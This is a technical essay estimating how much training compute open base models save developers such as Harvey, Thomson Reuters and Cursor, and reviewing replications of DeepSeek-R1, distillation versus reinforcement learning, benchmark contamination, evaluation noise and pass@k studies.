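Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, is much closer to the DeepSeek case. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes a legal model that the company built from Kimi K3, which was already post-trained, with the help of Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company. The training used about 150 Nvidia B300s for two months:

150 × 24 hours × 61 days ≈ 220,000 GPU-hours

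That is more chip-hours than R1 took, and on faster chips. Converting them to FLOPs depends on how busy the chips were. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI study, assume that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed. Their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent instead, and the R1-Zero figures above work out at about 2 to 4 per cent. A B300 peaks at roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so Tenet's chip time corresponds to:

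- 1 per cent of peak: 2 × 10²² FLOP
- 5 per cent of peak: 9 × 10²² FLOP
- 20 per cent of peak: 4 × 10²³ FLOP

The true figure is probably towards the bottom of this range. Harvey reports 150 training steps in each pass through its data, with 64 rollouts per step, and says that a single rollout can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Harvey also used LoRA, which freezes K3's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, removing about a third of the usual training arithmetic. Even if every rollout had 300,000 tokens, one pass would take only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so Harvey would have needed a great many passes to reach the top of the range.

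Moonshot AI lists 104 billion active parameters for K3. If K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, about as many as K2.5, its pretraining took roughly 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Tenet added at most about 2 per cent to that. Harvey's 150 chips, running at 35 per cent of peak in 16-bit arithmetic, would have taken about five years to repeat K3's pretraining.

Thomson Reuters had a larger cluster and started from a smaller base. Chen and colleagues explain that the figure of under $450,000 covers the chips for three weeks of training on the larger model. If all 368 of the team's B200s ran for the whole period, that makes about 185,000 GPU-hours at $2.43 each, a plausible rental price. If the chips ran at 5 to 35 per cent of peak, a range wide enough to cover both reinforcement learning and ordinary training, the run used between 8 × 10²² and 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

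The underlying Qwen model has 17 billion active parameters. Assuming 30 trillion tokens again, its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Thomson Reuters avoided between 85 and 98 per cent of the compute in the two final runs combined. The team's own cluster could still have done that pretraining in about four months at 35 per cent utilisation. At the same rental price, and with utilisation between 15 and 35 per cent, it would have cost roughly $3 million to $6 million.

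The final run cost about $450,000, little more than 1 per cent of the programme's $40 million budget, which covers staff, compute, legal and other experts, and outside suppliers. Most of the budget went on research, engineering and experiments over a period much longer than the three months it took to develop the models. The team expects to reuse this work, so the next model should cost less, but an institution starting from nothing can't expect to build a model like Thomson for $450,000.

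### Why the share varies so much

The saved share is the base's compute divided by the sum of the base's compute and the developer's own:

share saved = base ÷ (base + own training)

| Model | Compute in the base | Developer's own training | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (if built by an outsider) | 2.78 million H800-hours | 0.15 million H800-hours | 95% |
| Tenet | about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 30 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²² to 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 98% or more |
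| Thomson, larger model | about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 30 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 85–98% |
| Composer 2 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25% |
| Composer 2.5 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 15% |

Starting from an open base saved Cursor about a seventh of the total training compute for Composer 2.5, and saved Harvey nearly all of the compute for Tenet. Most of the difference comes from how much training each company chose to add. If Cursor had stopped after 3 × 10²³ FLOP of its own training, its base, K2.5, would have supplied 95 per cent of the compute in the model.

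The base's share of total compute fell from 25 to 15 per cent between the two Composer models because Cursor nearly doubled its own contribution. The saving did not change, since both models start from the same K2.5 checkpoint and so avoided the same 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Conversely, if a developer doubles its own training compute and switches to a base that took twice as much compute to train, the share stays the same although the saving doubles.

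For a developer with few chips, the absolute amount of compute saved is more useful than the share, because the developer can compare it with what those chips can supply. The base's share of the finished model's compute shows how much the developer still had to supply, as a fraction of the total. A low share can mean that the base was small, but in Cursor's case it mainly shows that the company had enough compute for a great deal of further training.

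### The experiments behind a base

These figures exclude the compute used for experiments before each final run. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research and development compute went into the final training of released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total spending per $1 of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
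| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The spending figures for the two Chinese companies come from documents they filed before selling shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with models released about a quarter later, then converted the models' estimated FLOPs into dollars. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different assumptions about chip prices, utilisation and missing FLOP counts.

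These estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent, close to Z.ai's, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending mostly covers computing it bought from others and leaves out the hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent. Still, only very large errors would overturn the finding that most of the money went on something other than final runs.

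If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the $5.6 million it took to train V3-Base would correspond to between $25 million and $58 million of research compute. DeepSeek warns that its figure leaves out earlier research and smaller experiments on network designs, algorithms and data. But the research figure is an upper estimate of what the base saves a follower, because part of any laboratory's research budget goes to post-training, unreleased models and ideas for the next generation. DeepSeek also published much of what it learned from its experiments, and other developers can use those findings without the weights. Denain and Wu similarly note that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost.

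If that argument is right, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, since they have less to find out. MiniMax fits this pattern, but it may also have had help from distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Z.ai doesn't fit, and Denain and Wu sensibly draw no conclusion from three companies.

Published methods are also harder to use than they look. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and performed much worse, because it lacked several of DeepSeek's improvements. A team with older methods could have used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and still not produced a replacement for V3-Base. Running V3's design efficiently was hard too. The model's blocks sit on many different chips, and Epoch AI calculates that in a straightforward set-up, passing tokens between chips could easily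 have taken longer than the entire 55-day run. DeepSeek had to schedule most of this traffic to happen while the chips were calculating. A developer who downloads the weights gets the result of that engineering without repeating it.

Counting experiments makes the absolute saving several times larger, but it doesn't necessarily change the base's share of the combined cost. If the base's maker and the follower both spend $8 in total for every $1 of final training, the share stays the same. It falls if the follower spends proportionally more on experiments, as Thomson Reuters did. Applying the ratios in the table to the $3 million to $6 million estimated above suggests that the base it used might represent $12 million to $64 million of research compute. Thomson Reuters' programme cost $40 million, so the base would account for about a quarter to three-fifths of the combined cost, instead of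 85 to 98 per cent. This comparison understates the base's share, because Thomson Reuters' budget includes salaries and the estimate for Alibaba's model doesn't. Even so, the share looks much smaller when the follower's own research is included.

### What the totals leave out

**Failed and preparatory runs.** DeepSeek reports that V3's pretraining never had to restart from an earlier checkpoint, so the main run wasted little compute. Before training R1, DeepSeek tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, which are not included in R1's reported training cost of $294,000. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that this was the first time the company had acknowledged owning A100s. Cursor's engineers found that using a slightly less exact method of division in 4-bit arithmetic made training break down after roughly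 a hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

**Other models and other machines.** DeepSeek's table lists only 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training, but that stage used reasoning distilled from an R1-series model, and the figure excludes the compute used to make that model. Harvey used another Moonshot model to grade Tenet's work against an average of 50 criteria per task. Programming tasks also need CPUs, because each rollout has to edit and run real code. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes clusters that can each manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines for this. Counts of GPU-hours leave all of this out, as do FLOP estimates based on the model's parameters. Pretraining needs nothing similar, so these omissions understate the compute that post-training takes and overstate the share that an open base saves.

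FLOP counts also greatly understate the cost of a run with low utilisation, such as R1-Zero's, because developers rent chips by the hour and pay for them whether or not they are busy. Denain and Wu's ratios measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle while engineers fix faults or wait for the next job. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the companies' FLOPs than of their spending.

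Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the time a FLOP takes depends on the precision used. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Its chips averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is 35 per cent of an H800's 16-bit peak but, by Epoch AI's estimate, only 23 per cent of its 8-bit peak. During reinforcement learning, Cursor used 4-bit numbers in the forward pass of the largest part of the network and 8-bit numbers in the backward pass. A FLOP in Composer 2 may therefore have taken much less chip time than a FLOP in Kimi K2.5. Precision also affects Tenet's range, which assumes the 16-bit peak. If Harvey's chips ran at the same percentages of their 8-bit peak, all three figures would double.

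An open base spares a developer the data work of pretraining, but the developer still has to obtain data for specialised training. Harvey built about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a set of client documents and a marking scheme, and worked with Mercor, a company that supplies human experts, to produce and correct the data. Thomson Reuters paid lawyers and other specialists, and it already owned large legal and news databases. Free weights don't reduce these costs, which may be a bigger obstacle than chips for a developer without such experts or records.

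## What replications of reasoning models on open bases showed

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, but not the training data or many of the settings. Many groups tried to reproduce the model over the next few months, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared the main attempts. Most groups took a smaller downloadable model with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, usually one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and tried to give it the same kind of reasoning. The replications are therefore a fair test of what a team can add to an open base. The usual benchmark was the 2024 AIME, on which R1 scored 79.8 per cent and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2.

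### Reinforcement learning on an open base

Some teams followed R1-Zero in applying reinforcement learning directly to a true base model. The smallest of these projects, TinyZero, used Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives the AIME scores that Zhang and colleagues collected for larger projects. A dash marks a figure they don't give.

| Model | True base | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
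| SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 | 36.7 | – |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | – | 43.3 | – |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 130,000 | 56.4 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek's own test | Qwen2.5-32B | – | 47.0 | – |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 | 48.1 | 36.0 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 50.0 | – |
| VAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | – | 60.4 | – |

Two more projects on the 32-billion-parameter base, VC-PPO and SRPO, scored 48.8 and 50.0. That puts five teams' runs within three points of each other, despite different algorithms and very different amounts of data. The method works outside DeepSeek, but it left these models about 30 points behind R1.

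DAPO, from the Chinese company ByteDance, matched the others with few training problems because it wasted less of its training. It discards groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, which provide no training signal in GRPO, and samples again. It loosens the clipping rule for increases in probability, so unlikely tokens can become likely more easily. It also weights every token equally, whereas GRPO gives less weight to tokens in long answers. ByteDance reworded the training problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a checker rarely misreads. VAPO kept several of these changes and restored the second network that GRPO had dropped, which takes more compute.

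DeepScaleR, which people often list with these models, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning. Reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems raised its AIME 2024 score from 28.9 to 43.1. This gain shows what reinforcement learning can add after distillation, but it is little evidence of what the method can do with a true base model.

### Training on a stronger model's reasoning

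Other teams skipped reinforcement learning. They collected problems, had R1 write out its reasoning, threw away most of the attempts that reached wrong answers, and trained a smaller model to imitate the rest.

| Model | Starting point | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (post-trained) | 817 | 57.1 | 44.5 |
| s1.1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (post-trained) | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
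| OpenThoughts | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (post-trained) | 114,000 | 68.0 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B | Qwen2.5-32B (true base) | 800,000 | 72.6 | – |
| AM | Qwen2.5-32B (true base) | 1.4 million | 72.7 | – |
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (post-trained) | 94,000 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (true base) | 800,000 | 55.5 | – |

The s1 team started with 59,000 questions from 16 sources and filtered them for quality, difficulty and variety until 1,000 were left. Few of the reasoning traces in these collections run past 20,000 tokens. Even if all 1,000 were that long, one pass through them would take

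6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (1,000 × 20,000) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is about three hours on a single H800 at 35 per cent of its peak speed. Sky-T1, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct shortly before R1 came out, used traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview instead. The group put the cost of training at under $450.

Going from about 1,000 examples to 800,000 added roughly 15 points on AIME 2024. The first thousand examples therefore produced most of the improvement, though the comparison overstates their effect because LIMO and s1.1 began with a model that Alibaba had already post-trained, and both teams chose their examples carefully. LIMO also drew on human solutions and models other than R1.

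DeepSeek also fine-tuned Meta's Llama models on its 800,000 examples. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, then scored 50.4 on AIME 2024, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, scored 70.0. Distillation therefore works on models other than Qwen, but Qwen had an advantage in mathematics. A distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters scored 69.7, about the same as the Llama model five times its size.

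### One base, two methods

The replications differ in too many ways to separate the base's contribution from the teacher's. An experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* comes much closer. DeepSeek trained two copies of one true base, Qwen2.5-32B. The first had more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The second had only supervised training on the 800,000 examples, about three-quarters of which contained reasoning from an R1 checkpoint.

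| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distillation alone | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2024, majority vote of 64 attempts | 60.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| MATH-500 (500 competition problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every test. DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained through reinforcement learning alone needs enormous computing power and may still not match one distilled from a strong teacher model.

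DeepSeek doesn't give the cost of either run, but its other figures allow an estimate. The examples average 5,355 tokens, which makes 4.3 billion tokens in all, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8.6 to 12.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 35 per cent of peak speed, distillation would take 1,300 to 2,000 H800 hours, or up to $4,000 at $2 an hour. The reinforcement learning run had 512 rollouts per step and about 5 million in total, nearly as many as R1-Zero. If rollout length and chip utilisation matched R1-Zero's, the run took roughly 85,000 hours. A model this size is easier to run than DeepSeek-V3, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, distillation probably cost a few per cent as much as reinforcement learning, and it scored 26 points higher. Refinements of the algorithm have since closed roughly half of that gap, with VAPO's 60.4 the best result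 on the same base.

The base made as much difference as the method. R1-Zero used almost the same number of rollouts as the Qwen run, but it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and scored 77.9 on AIME 2024. Changing the base made a difference of about 31 points, and changing the method about 26. A distilled Qwen model in effect benefits from two bases. It starts from Qwen's pretrained weights, and it imitates solutions that R1 could find only because DeepSeek had pretrained a much larger model. A developer who downloads the traces can build on both bases without paying to pretrain either.

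DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. As the answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek attributed this to the models' size and recommended larger ones. But size can't be the whole explanation, because SimpleRL-Zero, Oat-Zero and MiMo all made progress with 7-billion-parameter models. Two of them used Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had trained specifically for mathematics. A base model's earlier training seems to matter at least as much as its size.

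Distillation and reinforcement learning also combine well. Skywork-OR1 started from DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model and added reinforcement learning on about 105,000 mathematics problems and some programming problems. It scored 79.7 on AIME 2024, a tenth of a point below R1, with about a twentieth of R1's total parameters. By the spring of 2025, a team without R1's base could match R1 on this one test if it started from a model distilled from R1.

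### Rewards at random

These scores may overstate how much a modest amount of training can do. In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues showed that a good part of the improvement on the most popular base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, didn't depend on the reward being right. They trained the model with the usual GRPO reinforcement learning, then replaced the correct reward with steadily worse ones and measured the improvement on MATH-500.

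| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3 and on OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the worthless rewards mostly had no effect or made performance worse.

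Shao and colleagues traced part of the explanation to Qwen2.5-Math often writing a short Python program as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the program. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time when they contained code and 28.0 per cent when they didn't. The model had learned to solve problems this way in pretraining, and training with any of the bad rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65 per cent to around 90 per cent.

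In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the way coin-toss rewards strengthen one habit over another to GRPO's clipping rule. The upward and downward pushes from such rewards should otherwise cancel out. Under the rule, once a token's probability has risen by more than a set proportion, say 20 per cent, further rewards for it have no effect but penalties still do, so the net effect is to lower it again. A token that already has a probability of 0.9 never reaches this limit, because a 20 per cent rise would take it above 1. Over many random updates, whatever the model already tended to do therefore becomes more common.

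According to the revised abstract, such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The result plainly suits the elicitation account of Nathan Lambert, one of the paper's authors. It is a reason for caution about experiments on Qwen, but it doesn't show that correct rewards are useless. OLMo 2 improved significantly only when the rewards were correct. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than all the models in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

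Some of the gain may also come from poor measurement of the base model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model with improved reasoning should at least beat the same base with a few solved examples in its prompt, which requires no training. Many papers compared their trained model with a base prompted in an unfamiliar format. If the base could already solve a problem but formatted its answer wrongly, training that fixes the formatting looks like a large improvement in mathematics.

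### Problems the model had seen before

A month later, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Fudan University, offered a simpler explanation for Qwen's gains. The group gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of these unfinished problems. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems from May 2025, Qwen's exact completions fell to zero. This strongly suggests that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training text.

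The same test casts doubt on the replications' main benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed six of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME and none from 2025. Nearly all the models with both scores in the two tables above scored 7 to 19 points lower on the 2025 exam. Contamination could explain the drop, but the 2025 exam may also have been harder. R1's score fell by about five points too, even though its developers had filtered exam questions out of the pretraining text.

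Test problems can also leak in later, through the fine-tuning examples. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the projects that published supervised data, only LIMO and Light-R1 described removing questions from the common tests. Light-R1 reported finding parts of MATH-500 in the data for OpenThoughts, Open-R1 and others. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from its pretraining data because they shared ten consecutive words with a test, and it admits that this filter misses paraphrases.

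To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems by computer and repeated the reinforcement learning. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen, random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains the earlier gains. Their case for contamination is more convincing than their case against mathematical strength. The new problems are long chains of operations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, quite unlike contest mathematics, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

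*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation, proposing that bad rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) responds to the memory explanation by arguing that the known leaks concern test sets such as MATH-500, whereas its training problems come from collections not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's sources. This answers only part of the objection, since a model trained on clean problems can still get an inflated score on a test it has memorized.

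The best reply to the contamination explanation comes from experiments on other bases. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with coin-toss rewards on prompts that contained only an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5. Removing the instruction sharply changed the outcome. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Such training has no answers to reward and no questions that could trigger recall of memorised ones, so contamination can't be the only cause. The checkpoint must have had much more skill than its first score suggested. It is unclear why Shao and colleagues saw no such effect in OLMo 2, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), an October review, still calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

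DeepSeek also addressed a related concern, that newer base models had already learned long reasoning from text written by other models. Its own V3-Base was trained on web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before the first o1 model. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME and 18.1 per cent on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 per cent for Alibaba's own post-trained version. The 2025 exam took place after the base model's release, so the gain on it can't come from memorized questions, and reinforcement learning must have done more than uncover leaked answers. The model's 2025 score was still far below R1's.

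For a developer with few chips, it may not matter much whether training added a skill or brought out one the base model already had, so long as the model has it afterward. But the difference matters for forecasting. If much of the gain came from skills the base already had, results on Qwen2.5 don't carry over to a base that behaves differently, and a second round of training may bring out less. Whether reinforcement learning can go beyond what a base contains is a separate dispute.

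### What thirty problems can show

The AIME in these comparisons has 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Oat-Zero's lead over SimpleRL-Zero is two problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Changing the chips and software moved scores by up to 8 points, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, moved them by up to 15.

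Part of this noise follows from simple arithmetic. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 problems, the standard deviation of a single run is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30) ≈ 9 points

Averaging over 64 runs, as DeepSeek did, cuts it to about 1. Several replication teams averaged over five runs or reported only one. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten. Eight runs are not quite enough even for a recent model. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the eight-run average for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024 was 67.9, 70.8 or 71.7, depending on the seed. Averaging also doesn't measure how the model would do on 30 different problems.

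When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the small models under identical conditions, most of the gains from reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model were within the noise. Reinforcement learning did raise the scores of Qwen2.5-Math bases, but often not to the level of Alibaba's own post-trained versions. Open-Reasoner-Zero was a consistent exception. The gains from supervised training on reasoning traces held up well, including on newer tests.

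The scores for DeepSeek's test, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO (47.0, 48.1 and 50.0) are therefore too close to rank. The 26-point gap between distillation and reinforcement learning on the same base is far too large to be chance, since DeepSeek averaged 64 runs, and the gap also appears on the programming test. This makes supervised training on a strong teacher's traces the best-supported of the low-compute methods, though it depends on someone else having trained the teacher.

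### VibeThinker and the small models of 2026

The most striking follow-up to the replications comes from Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (November 2025) introduced VibeThinker-1.5B, and *VibeThinker-3B* (June 2026) introduced a model twice the size. Xu, Liu and colleagues built the larger model from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a true base model that was by then well over a year old.

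Their recipe combines the two methods of 2025. Strong teacher models, unnamed in the report, wrote several different solutions to each problem. The team trained the base on all of these solutions five times, then twice more on only the hardest, which had reasoning traces of at least 5,000 tokens and came from problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in at least three-quarters of its attempts. During this stage the team saved the versions of the model that could find the widest range of valid solutions and averaged their weights.

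Reinforcement learning followed, first on mathematics, then on programming, then on science. The algorithm is a variant of GRPO that gives each problem a weight based on the share of rollouts that solve it:

weight = exp(−γ × distance of that share from one half)

The constant γ sets how sharply the weight falls. Problems the model solves half the time count most, and those it nearly always or never solves count least. A later phase gave slightly higher rewards to shorter correct answers. Finally, the team trained one model on the best solutions from all three subjects and added a round of reinforcement learning for following instructions.

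| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 (a harder contest) | 89.3 | 73.8 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 76.4 | 48.7 | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| OJBench (harder programming) | 38.6 | 23.5 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 76.2 | 87.6 | 91.9 |

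Contamination of the base can't explain the result in the first row, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 long before the 2026 exam. Xu and colleagues also tested VibeThinker on 32 problems from LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, with four attempts at each. It passed 123 of the 128 attempts, compared with 127 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Each of VibeThinker's mathematics scores is an average of at least 16 runs, so seed noise is small.

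The comparison with other models is looser. *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, an essay on the researcher Sebastian Raschka's website, notes that the rivals' benchmark scores come from their own reports and from leaderboards, so the testing conditions differ. It also warns against mixing VibeThinker-3B's ordinary scores with a second set that uses far more computing per question. For the second set, the model writes 32 solutions, picks out five key claims in each and checks them. A solution's weight is the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power, so one failed claim cuts the weight to 0.8⁵, or about a third. This method raises the AIME 2026 score to 97.1.

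The essay notes that Weibo discloses neither its total GPU-hours nor any experiment isolating each stage, so readers can't tell how much Alibaba's base, the teacher models and Weibo's reinforcement learning each contributed to the result. VibeThinker shows that a very small open base can hold the skills needed for contest mathematics, but not that a team could have put them there cheaply without access to much stronger models.

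A high AIME score also does not mean the model is close to the frontier in general. By 2026 most strong models scored above 90 on the exam, so at most three problems separated them. The gaps are wider on harder tests, with VibeThinker up to 20 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on OJBench. VibeThinker beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the LeetCode problems, 123 passes to 111, but few programmers would choose a 3-billion-parameter model over Opus for their work on that basis.

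Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning about checkable problems compresses well into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs many. VibeThinker's weak score on GPQA Diamond fits this proposal, and the extra checking raises it only to 72.9. But Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger, scores six points higher on that test while doing much worse at mathematics, so size can't account for all of VibeThinker's weakness. The choice of a coding base and the emphasis on mathematics in training probably contributed.

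The same unevenness was visible in 2025. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME 2024, 28.9 to 9.3, but trailed it by 16 points on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Even in the full-size model, gains in mathematics carried over only partly to software engineering. R1 doubled DeepSeek-V3's AIME score, from 39.2 to 79.8, but rose only from 42.0 to 49.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because each attempt took so long to check. According to VibeThinker's model card, Weibo didn't train it to use tools or to program as an agent. Companies such as Cursor sell these skills, and training them requires the slow, expensive rollouts that the cheap replications avoided.

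## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out what the base has

A developer who downloads a base model needs to know what further training can achieve. On the strictest version of the elicitation view, reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the base model already has, so more chips can bring the developer closer to the base model's limit but not past it. Since 2025, researchers have tested this view mainly by giving the base model many attempts at each problem and checking whether it ever succeeds.

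### Counting attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a test has four problems, and reinforcement learning changes the model's chance of solving each one as follows.

| Problem | Chance per attempt, before | Chance per attempt, after | At least one success in 128, before | At least one success in 128, after |
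|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 5% | 65% | 99.9% | 100% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 16% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

The last two columns are calculated as 1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸, where p is the chance of solving the problem on a single attempt. Pass@1 nearly quadruples, but pass@128 stays at 75 per cent because the trained model still can't solve problem D. Training can also lower pass@128. If it had improved A and B but cut the chance on C to 0.1 per cent, pass@1 would still have risen to 44 per cent, but pass@128 would have fallen to 53 per cent.

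Researchers don't know p, so they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of 256 attempts are right, pass@128 is 1 − (128 × 127) ÷ (256 × 255), or about 75 per cent. That is the chance that a random half of the attempts includes at least one of the two right ones.

### Base models catch up

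The argument began with a Tsinghua University study, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The mathematics models all started from true base models, and the others started from models that had already had some post-training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them.

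In one run, the team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a true base model, on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives the trained model's scores on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
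| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the 2024 AIME, the same base solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that another group had trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of 50 programming problems, the base solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base did not solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base limits what current reinforcement learning can do. The distilled model they tested scored clearly higher than its base at every k (the number of attempts per problem), so a developer with a strong teacher model can use distillation to get past that limit.

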